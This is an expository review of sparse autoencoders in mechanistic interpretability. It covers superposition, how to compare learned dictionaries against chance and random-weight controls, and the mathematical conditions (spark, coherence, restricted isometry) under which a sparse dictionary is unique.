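# What Evidence Would Show That a Neural Network Has a Canonical Sparse Feature Basis

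## Sparse features and what a canonical basis would be

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and how those quantities produce its behaviour. The work depends on choosing the right parts to examine. A language model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything on its own. One popular approach is to rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a large set that a second, smaller network has learned. Many different sets work reasonably well. It is an open question whether one of them is canonical, meaning that it is the network's own set of basic parts and any good enough method would arrive at it.

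### Activations as sparse sums

When a network reads a text x, each layer produces a vector of d numbers, the layer's activation vector f(x). In the two text-embedding models that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, examined, d is 3,072 and 4,096. The linear representation hypothesis is a guess about what these vectors consist of. It supposes that the network represents many separate features (the text mentions cats, the text is about algebraic geometry), that each feature i has its own fixed direction a_i in the space of activations, and that the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the input at hand:

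f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M, or in short f(x) = Az(x).

The columns of the matrix A are the directions. The vector z(x) holds the strengths, which Peng and colleagues take to be zero or positive. It is sparse, meaning that nearly all the strengths are zero for any one text. In their example, a headline about Djokovic overwhelming Nadal at Wimbledon, a handful of features would be active (tennis, the two players, a championship match, England, a decisive win) and the thousands of others would be off.

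Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which linear directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which only some concepts take this form. They find support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one. A list of directions cannot fully describe a network that also represents things in some other way.

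Superposition is the further idea that M, the number of features, is larger than d, the number of dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so some feature directions must overlap, and measuring the activation along one also picks up a little of its neighbours. This interference stays small if few features are active at a time. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that with at most k features active at once, a width of order k² log M is enough for a single linear map to read all M strengths to a fixed accuracy. The number of features a layer can hold may therefore grow exponentially with its width. For a nonlinear decoder, a smaller width of order k log(M/k) is enough. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines features as being in superposition only if their directions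 overlap and one decoder can still recover each strength to within a stated error.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If feature 1 has strength 2, feature 2 has strength 1 and feature 3 has strength 0, the activation vector is 2a₁ + a₂ = (2, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87).

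The activation vector (1.5, 0.87) does not determine the strengths on its own. Strengths of (2, 1, 0) produce it, but so do (3, 2, 1) and infinitely many others, because the three directions add up to zero and raising every strength by the same amount changes nothing. Only (2, 1, 0), the strengths we started from, has no negative values and leaves at least one feature off. Assuming sparsity does not recover the strengths if all three features are equally active. The activation vector is then (0, 0), the same as when none are active, so no method could tell the two cases apart.

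This is why "basis" is a loose word. In linear algebra, a basis gives every vector exactly one set of coefficients. A collection of more than d directions never does, so an extra requirement, here sparsity, is needed to choose one set. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "overcomplete linear basis", and many people still say "feature basis", though "dictionary" is more accurate.

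### The sparse autoencoder

In a real network nobody knows A or z. All a researcher has is a great many activation vectors, and both the directions and the strengths must come out of those. This is the problem of sparse dictionary learning, which is older than language models; *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) traces it to work by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a cheap way to attack it. Write h for an activation vector. The SAE has two halves:

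encoder: ẑ = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec ẑ + b_dec

The vector ẑ is the code for the input, and each of its entries is the activation of one latent, a unit the SAE has learned. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs does more. Column i of W_dec is the direction that latent i contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. The researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary size, before training. Training then adjusts the weights to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small on average while pushing the code to be sparse.

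Two ways of encouraging sparsity are common. The older one adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the latent activations. A larger λ gives sparser codes but worse reconstructions, and it also shrinks the activations that remain nonzero. Doubling the length of every decoder direction and halving every activation would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at 1. The alternative, TopK, keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero. It needs no penalty, but it allows the same number of active latents for every input, however complicated.

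In the plane example, suppose an SAE has found the three correct directions and its encoder measures h = (1.5, 0.87) along them, giving 1.5, 0 and −1.5. With the negative value set to zero, the code is (1.5, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), and the squared error is 0.75. Feature 2 is missing from the code because its overlap with feature 1 cancelled it. The correct code, (2, 1, 0), has no error. With an L1 penalty, the training loss is 3λ for the correct code and 0.75 + 1.5λ for the faulty one, so the correct code has the lower loss for any λ below 0.5, but the encoder doesn't produce it. Different encoder weights could help on this input, but no weights work for every input, because feature 1 is active across 240 degrees of the plane and a latent of this type can only be active on a half-plane.

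*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the general problem. An SAE encoder replaces a search for the best sparse code with one quick pass, so its code may be worse than the one a search would find. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in this weakness, because a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot read, whereas an SAE encoder resembles the network's own layers and so should be roughly as powerful as they are. Both points seem right. A method that is too weak will miss features that are there, but strengthening it too much may lead it to find features that the network cannot read.

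Garg and colleagues show that the direction along which a network writes a feature can differ from the direction that best reads it, because a good reading direction has to avoid picking up what the other features write. A latent's encoder row and decoder column can therefore point different ways without indicating failure. In f(x) = Az(x), the columns of A are the writing directions, so the decoder estimates them.

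### Neurons and the "true features"

Single neurons were the first candidates for the network's basic parts, but they were poor ones because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Superposition would explain them, because if a network represents more features than it has neurons, each neuron has to help represent several features.

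Superposition isn't the only explanation for polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that two features stored at right angles, with no overlap, will both show up in both neurons if their directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a reason to look for other directions, but they don't prove that the directions outnumber the dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

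Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. Many latents fired in one recognisable kind of context. Larger dictionaries drew finer distinctions. For example, the smallest had one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), while the next size up had three. The researchers conjectured that all these dictionaries approximate one idealised set of "true features", which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's size had no limit, and which smaller dictionaries cover more coarsely. If so, the choice of size matters little, because a small dictionary is a fair summary of a large one. They were agnostic about whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the similar latents they found in two separately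 trained models supported the first view.

### Unique, complete and atomic

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition of canonical units. A set of units is canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic.

A set of directions is unique if no rival set does equally well. Two sets are not rivals if they differ only in the order of their directions, or only in scale, as when a direction's length is doubled and its activations are halved. Sign is arbitrary only where activations can be negative, because flipping a direction leaves the product unchanged only if its activations are flipped too. In an ordinary SAE activations are never negative, so a latent pointing the opposite way is a different latent. If the lengths are also fixed at 1, only the order is arbitrary.

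Uniqueness really does fail if the features "sidewalk" and "tree" always occur together in some body of text, in varying proportions. Their joint contribution to the activation then always falls in the wedge between their two directions. Any two directions in the same plane that form a wider wedge containing this one can produce the same contributions, also with two active latents and no negative strengths, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair over another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes from cases like this that nobody should read an SAE as revealing "the" unique feature basis. That goes a little far, because the tie depends on the sample of text, and adding some trees without sidewalks may break it. But uniqueness does always require assumptions about the data, and mathematicians have proved which assumptions suffice.

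A feature basis is complete if it includes everything the network represents. In an example of a gap from Leask and colleagues, an SAE with 1,536 latents, trained on the language model GPT-2 small, has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but an SAE with 768 latents trained on the same layer has no similar latent.

Atomic means that no unit is a compound of others. Leask and colleagues found a latent for Albert Einstein whose direction they could approximate by combining directions for science, famous people, Germany and so on. To explain why compounds arise, they use a toy network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. Sparsity training favours the nine latents because their penalty is lower. If the directions for "blue"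 and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, the L1 penalty for the pair is 2λ, while a single "blue square" direction of length 1 needs strength 1.41 and has a penalty of 1.41λ.

Peng and colleagues describe an opposing pressure that favours separate parts over compounds. In a vocabulary that has the word "sidewalktree" but no separate words for its parts, mentioning a lone tree would take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so the saving would be lost. Whether training yields compounds or parts thus depends on how often the parts appear separately, how many latents there are, and how many may be active at once. These are facts about the experiment, not about how the network stores colour and shape.

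A set of latents can have some of the three properties and lack others. In the toy network, the nine combinations are complete but not atomic. Removing "green" from the six basic latents leaves a set that is atomic but incomplete. Leask and colleagues concluded from experiments on dictionaries of different sizes that no single size provides all three properties, and they were unsure whether canonical units exist.

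### Existence, recovery and use

People who say that a network "has" a canonical basis may mean any of three things. The existence claim is that the activations are sparse sums of atoms, which are the members of one privileged dictionary. The recovery claim is that present methods find this dictionary. The use claim is that the network's later layers compute with its atoms. Shi and colleagues draw similar distinctions in a scale of claims about features, which separates reading a feature's value from the activations, identifying its direction, and showing that changing it alters the network's behaviour by the proposed route.

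Disagreement between SAEs is direct evidence that they have not recovered a canonical basis, but only indirect evidence that none exists. Suppose a network has exactly 10,000 atoms, and two researchers train SAEs with 1,000 latents each, one on recipes and one on court judgments. Neither dictionary has room for all the atoms, and nothing pushes the two towards the same 1,000. If the researchers also allow too few active latents per input, some latents will be blends of several atoms, which Peng and colleagues call molecules. In their example, a latent from a dictionary of 4,096 fired on both mathematical transforms and the Transformers films, and they could break it up into latents from a dictionary of 131,072. (They treated the larger dictionary's latents as stand-ins for atoms, which assumes much of what is in dispute.) The encoder's shortcomings can also cause differences, so two SAEs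 could disagree a great deal even if the network's atoms are definite.

A sceptic can fairly object that this makes the existence of a canonical basis impossible to refute, since any disagreement can be explained away. Answering the objection requires a theory from which we can predict in advance which latents should agree and which should not. Peng and colleagues offer such a theory. Under their assumptions, larger dictionaries recover more of the atoms, starting with those most frequent in the data. If the frequent atoms failed to reappear, that would count against the theory.

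Agreement can be just as misleading. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, returns the same directions on every run over the same data, apart from sign and exact ties. It would do so even for a network with no atoms, so the agreement comes from the method and the data. SAEs that share a method and data could agree for the same reason. Two SAEs trained with the same penalty on the toy network of colours and shapes might both learn the nine compounds and match latent for latent, yet both miss the separate colours and shapes. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with their own cross-model matches, since similar latents in two models might still come from dictionary learning that errs in a consistent way. Good scores on the usual evaluations don't settle the matter either. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely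 move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

Showing that a network uses a feature requires intervening on it. An SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could in principle reflect patterns in the text that the network represents but doesn't use. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable random one-layer networks already allow a linear readout of whether any given pair of inputs is on, even though no later layer has been trained to use that information. Bricken and colleagues did intervene. They subtracted a latent for Arabic script from the activations and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, which links the latent to the model's behaviour. This doesn't show that the latent is an atom, since pushing the toy network along "blue square" would presumably change its output too. Barez and colleagues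 make the same point about refusal in language models. Researchers have found a single direction that switches refusal on and off, but this doesn't establish whether that direction is the only way the model represents refusal, or all of it.

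## Measuring agreement between dictionaries and ruling out other causes of it

Much of the evidence about a canonical basis comes from training two SAEs and measuring how alike their latents are. The result depends heavily on the measure. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs from three seeds (a seed fixes the random starting point of a training run) on images of handwritten digits. They found that 48% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE by one common measure, but 1.7% did by a stricter one.

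### Pairing latents by direction

Comparisons between dictionaries usually start with the cosine similarity of two directions u and v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some researchers, including Jedryszek and Crook, ignore the sign, which treats a latent and its opposite as the same even though they are not interchangeable.

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so comparing SAEs A and B first requires matching their latents. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B, and several latents in A can share the same match. The average cosine similarity of these pairs is the mean maximum cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total similarity. If A has three near-copies of a base64 latent and B has only one, nearest-neighbour matching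 gives three matches, while one-to-one matching gives one.

For SAEs of equal size, the choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching has made little difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports almost the same fraction of shared latents under both rules. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the sets of latents matched under the two rules had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. The choice matters more for SAEs of different sizes, because one-to-one matching leaves the larger SAE's surplus latents without partners, however close their nearest neighbours are.

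Including the encoder in the comparison matters much more. Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They called a latent shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. This is the strict measure that lowered the figure for the digits from 48% to 1.7%. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, justifies the threshold on the grounds that it excludes more than 99% of latents whose encoder and decoder pairings disagree. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold, the fraction of matched latents changed, but the ranking of SAE types stayed the same.

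Agreement between the encoder and decoder pairings can't replace the threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if two runs converge on the same well-separated features, the probability that their encoder and decoder pairings coincide tends to 1. But the pairings can also coincide when the runs share no features. Many SAEs start training with the decoder set to the transpose of the encoder, so the pairings for two such SAEs coincide before training, even though no latent resembles its partner.

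A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the toy network of colours and shapes, "blue" and "square" are at right angles, and the compound direction "blue square" has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it matches both. Agreement at 0.7 is therefore poor evidence that the latents are atomic. Two directions can also match a third without matching each other, as "blue" and "square" do here.

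### What chance would produce

In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 768, the width of GPT-2 small, that is 0.036. The best of N such cosines is roughly √(2 ln N / d), so with 16,384 latents to choose from,

√(2 × 9.70 / 768) ≈ 0.16.

This formula slightly overestimates the average best cosine, which is nearer 0.14. A cosine of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from zero. The probability that even one pair from two random dictionaries of this size would reach 0.7 is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

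That margin shrinks quickly in smaller spaces. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derived the chance level more exactly and came within 0.03% of measured values for widths from 128 to 1,024. In a network of width 128, the mean best cosine between SAEs was 0.73, but chance alone gave about 0.30. The toy model in Bal's *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) has only eight dimensions, and its SAEs have 128 latents. If the sign is ignored, 128 random directions would match about 99% of its features at a threshold of 0.7, and about 11% at the 0.90 threshold Bal used.

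Two dictionaries can agree more than chance predicts without having any closely matching features. *Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns* (2026) compared small SAEs trained from five seeds on financial data. The mean matched cosine was 0.13, against 0.117 for random dictionaries. All 50 pairs of SAEs scored above the highest of 500 random draws, so the difference was real, but the best match among 3,200 pairs of latents had a cosine of only 0.23.

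Uniformly random directions are also a weak baseline, because a network's activations usually vary far more in some directions than in others. If both SAEs put their latents in the same 50 of the 768 dimensions, the best cosine expected by chance would be about 0.5. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations would be a fairer baseline.

### Comparing activations and codes

The decoder direction describes what a latent adds to the reconstruction, but not when the latent fires. Bal found latents whose decoder directions matched a planted feature almost perfectly but that never fired when the feature was present. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports decoder cosines of around 0.9 between separately trained networks, even though the encoders fail when moved from one network to the other.

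A researcher can check for this by running both SAEs on the same held-out inputs and correlating the activations of paired latents, as *PhysSAE* (2026) did for networks that solve physics equations. However, latents can correlate strongly even when their directions differ. If sidewalks and trees always appear together in the sample, a latent for one will correlate strongly with a latent for the other.

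A third measure, the Jaccard overlap of two latents, is the number of inputs on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. It ignores how strongly they fire, and the overlap expected by chance depends on how often they fire. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all inputs have an overlap of about 0.33, while two that each fire on 1% have an overlap of about 0.005. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore compared each latent with random sets of as many inputs as the latent fires on, and found that its latents seemed novel partly because they fire rarely. The overlap can also be low for latents with the same direction. If one SAE has a separate latent for "lion", its latent for words beginning with L may stay off at that word, while the other SAE's latent for L words fires.

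No single measure is enough. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the similarity between dictionaries' decoder directions could be within 1.5% of chance when reconstruction appeared to have converged. Longer training increased this similarity, but agreement between activations lagged behind.

### Agreement that comes from somewhere else

Two SAEs can agree far above chance for reasons unrelated to the network, such as a shared initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, had started from the same seed. They suspect this explains an earlier report of good matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

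The training objective can create agreement too. When Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the size of the weights to SAEs for the language model Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, though the network was the same. In one of these SAEs the penalty left 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the gain comes from having a smaller dictionary. Liu reports that reviving dead latents during training raised the mean best cosine to 0.888 at the tenth pass through the data, but it then fell below the level of SAEs trained without this step.

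Even without any such artefact, dictionaries might agree for reasons other than a true set of atoms. The network might represent animals, dogs and spaniels equally, and the dictionary size might determine which level of the hierarchy an SAE shows. The network's units might be subspaces, such as a plane in which the days of the week form a circle, and no pair of axes for that plane is better than another. The latents might reflect regularities of the text or of the SAE objective that would appear whatever the network had learned. Or the real units might be pieces of the network's weights, such as a mechanism for copying names, and directions in the activations might be by-products. The table lists what we would expect to see under each explanation.

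| Test | True set of atoms | Hierarchy with no preferred level | Subspaces, not directions | Regularities of data or objective | Units in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical conditions for uniqueness | Hold, at least for common atoms | Doubtful, as broad units are on whenever narrow ones are | Fail inside each subspace | May hold because of the data alone | No prediction |
| New SAE seed, same size | Common atoms return | The same level can return | Directions change, subspaces return | Latents return | Latents may or may not return |
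| Larger dictionary | Atoms already found persist; splitting ends | Splitting continues | Finer divisions of the same subspaces | Depends on data and sparsity level | No natural size |
| New data or type of SAE | Same atoms, if the data contain them | The level shifts | Directions shift, subspaces persist | Latents change | Latents may change, weight units don't |
| Separately trained network | Similar atoms possible, not required | Similar hierarchy possible | Similar subspaces possible | Latents return if the data are the same | Similar weight units possible |
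| Same architecture, random weights | Learned atoms disappear | Learned hierarchy disappears | Learned subspaces disappear | Agreement remains | Learned weight units disappear |
| Intervention on the network | Each atom has its own effect | Specific effects at every level | No axis is special | Latents do no better than control directions | Editing weight units works more cleanly |

Agreement between seeds is the simplest test to run, and only the subspace explanation clearly predicts that it will fail. Comparing dictionary sizes is better for telling atoms from a hierarchy, and testing a network with random weights is better for exposing regularities of the data or objective. Different explanations can be true of different latents in the same network, so a single average over all latents may hide which explanation applies to which latents.

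### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of randomised copy. The first kind had the weights from before training. The second had Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance in place of every weight matrix. The third was like the second but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors through which words enter the network. In a harsher control, the trained network received fresh noise in place of each embedding, so a word had no consistent vector. Their TopK SAEs had 32 active latents per input and 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions.

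For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of when the latent fires, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated the latent. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise-input control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in smaller models, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer networks. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas latents in randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few.

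A little algebra helps to explain how a random network can produce interpretable latents. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum, x = Dz. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which has the same sparse strengths z and a new dictionary WD. A random linear layer thus passes on the sparse structure of its input, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues saw signs that random nonlinear layers preserve it and may even sharpen it. An SAE that finds a "Wimbledon" latent in a random network may well be right about the activations. It has found a word that came in with the text. So a random network is not a network without a sparse dictionary, only one in which training has put nothing.

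Gerasimov and colleagues applied the same control to agreement instead of interpretability. For each latent, they counted how many independently trained SAEs contained a match, and called the latent stable if at least 95% did. When the SAEs had 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time, about half the latents from a trained GPT-2 were stable at a matching threshold of 0.7. With the same SAE settings on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable fraction collapsed across a wide range of thresholds, though explanations of the latents could still score highly. This is good evidence that the TopK objective and the raw text don't produce the agreement by themselves.

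However, the collapse may come from having too few latents rather than from a lack of learned features. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 16,384 latents can't give each token its own latent. SAEs trained on the random network may disagree because they merge different tokens. Repeating the comparison with more latents than tokens would test this. A random network also lacks some properties of trained activations, such as a concentration in a few dimensions, so the control doesn't rule out some sources of bias.

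### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder is trained. In the frozen-encoder version, the random encoder stays fixed while the firing thresholds and the decoder are trained. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.

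They trained these with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per input, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK rule across a batch of inputs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Probing is the accuracy with which the single best latent classifies a property of the text, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

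| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Fully trained SAEs did better than the random baselines in most of these comparisons, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the baselines "match" them. Across three layers of two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. The soft-frozen baseline comes close, including on interpretability, where it scored 0.88 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs.

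The latents of a soft-frozen decoder could still have learned quite a lot, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). A tighter limit of 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, and the scores then fall to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for causal editing. That is a modest loss for such a severe restriction, so the main criticism, that these benchmarks barely measure whether an SAE has found the right directions, still holds.

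Comparing decoders trained from different seeds would reveal soft freezing, because two soft-frozen latents that started at right angles and both moved as far as they could towards the same feature would have a cosine of only about 0.36. But two fully frozen decoders that shared a seed would agree perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues also observed that most decoder directions in an ordinary SAE were still close to their starting values when reconstruction had almost stopped improving, so the shared seed in Gemma Scope is a serious concern.

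An interpretable latent is evidence that the activations vary with a pattern that a person or a language model can describe. By itself, it doesn't show that training produced the pattern, that the latent is atomic, or that another SAE would find it. A large dictionary will contain some describable latents by chance, and roughly 30% of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The labelling can also be too generous. The cryptocurrency study applied one automatic labelling procedure to SAE latents, principal components, the units of a dense autoencoder and random projections, and the procedure's mean confidence was 0.81 or 0.82 for all four. Interpretability is more informative when compared between a trained network and its randomised copy. If the trained network yields latents for ideas that many different words can express, and the copy yields only latents for single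 words, training is the likely reason for the difference.

### Planted dictionaries

Random controls check whether a test succeeds when it shouldn't. A researcher can check for the opposite error by inventing a dictionary, generating artificial activations as sparse sums of its directions, and running the whole procedure on them. If the procedure doesn't recover the invented dictionary, its failure to find a canonical basis in a real network can't count as evidence against one.

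Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity level. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, explained about two thirds of the variance but found 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

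Low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has recovered the true features. In Bal's eight-dimensional model, which represents 22 features, a TopK SAE with k = 4 recovered all of them. With k = 13, the reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, but the SAE recovered only 11% of the features, which is what 128 random directions would achieve. Choosing k by reconstruction error would therefore have selected the wrong dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a similar failure with 256 planted features. None of 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and only 44 recovered any at a cosine of 0.95, although reconstruction errors were low. Heap and colleagues recovered the features in their own toy data almost perfectly, but only with enough latents and an L1 penalty within a limited range.

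In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked benchmark scores against the known truth for synthetic SAEs. Two of the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of benchmarks, failed several of the checks.

A planted dictionary is a fair control only if it is about as hard to recover as the real one. Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier studies often planted only about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs for language models commonly have 32 or more latents per dimension. Their own planted features are independent of one another, unlike real ones. It would also help to plant rival explanations, such as a hierarchy, because a test that passes on both atoms and a hierarchy can't distinguish them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly did this by planting 80 unrestricted features alongside 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds reliably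 found the 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 were also definite directions, so a region of activation space can have atoms even if SAEs consistently disagree about it.

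## Mathematical conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique

An SAE that misses a planted dictionary may have been trained badly, or the data may allow more than one dictionary. Mathematicians have proved conditions under which each activation vector has only one sparse code in a known dictionary, and separate conditions under which the activation vectors allow only one dictionary when it is unknown.

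### One code for a known dictionary

Let A be a dictionary of M unit-length directions in d dimensions, and call a code k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) defines the spark of A as the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero, with weights that are not all zero. The three directions in the plane from the earlier example have a spark of 3, because no two are parallel and the three add up to zero.

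If the spark is greater than 2k, every k-sparse code is unique. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ gave the same activation vector:

Az = Az′, so A(z − z′) = 0.

If z and z′ are different k-sparse codes for the same vector, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and the dictionary maps it to zero. Some set of at most 2k directions is therefore linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 2k. Conversely, if a weighted sum of at most 2k directions is zero and the weights are nonzero, moving terms across the equation until each side has at most k gives two different k-sparse codes for the same vector.

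The spark registers only exact dependence, but SAEs reconstruct with errors, so near-dependence matters too. The restricted isometry property deals with this. It requires that, for some δ below 1 and every 2k-sparse z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

A small δ means that any 2k directions are nearly at right angles to one another. If two k-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation vector to within ε, the property guarantees that they differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

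Checking either property directly means going through every set of 2k directions. Coherence, μ, is much easier to compute. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Schnass, 2014) defines it as the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Coherence also gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose p directions are linearly dependent, and take the one with the largest coefficient. The other p − 1 must cancel it, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so (p − 1)μ ≥ 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and k-sparse codes are unique whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

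### An SAE with 768 dimensions and 16,384 latents

In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, 16,384 directions can't all be nearly perpendicular. The smallest coherence they could possibly have, known as the Welch bound, is

√((M − d) / (d(M − 1))) = √(15,616 / (768 × 16,383)) ≈ 0.035.

The coherence guarantee then requires k < (1 + 28.4)/2 = 14.7, so it covers at most 14 active latents, while SAEs often use 64. A real dictionary would have a lower limit than this ideal one. Among the 134 million pairs formed by 16,384 random directions, the largest cosine is about 0.21, which lowers the limit to k = 2. A single pair of latents with a cosine of one third lowers it to 1.

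The spark allows a much larger k. Any 769 directions in 768 dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most 769 and k can be at most 384. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every matrix reaches this limit, but deciding whether a particular matrix does is NP-hard. At this limit, a tiny reconstruction error could also change the code completely, because 768 random directions in 768 dimensions are usually very close to dependent.

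The coherence limit is so low because it covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up. On average they partly cancel. Schnass proved that a dictionary can be identifiable at sparsity levels of order 1/μ² instead of 1/μ, which for μ = 0.035 means about 800 instead of 28, ignoring constant factors. The result is local, meaning that a suitable training objective has a peak at or near the true dictionary but may have others elsewhere. It also assumes that strengths are positive or negative at random, which helps the overlaps cancel, but SAE activations are never negative.

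### What non-negative codes change

Two opposite directions sum to zero, so one such pair reduces the spark to 2. The uniqueness theorem then guarantees nothing, even for k = 1, because strength 1 along one direction is the same as strength −1 along the other. This is a practical problem because trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite latents, according to earlier work cited in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026).

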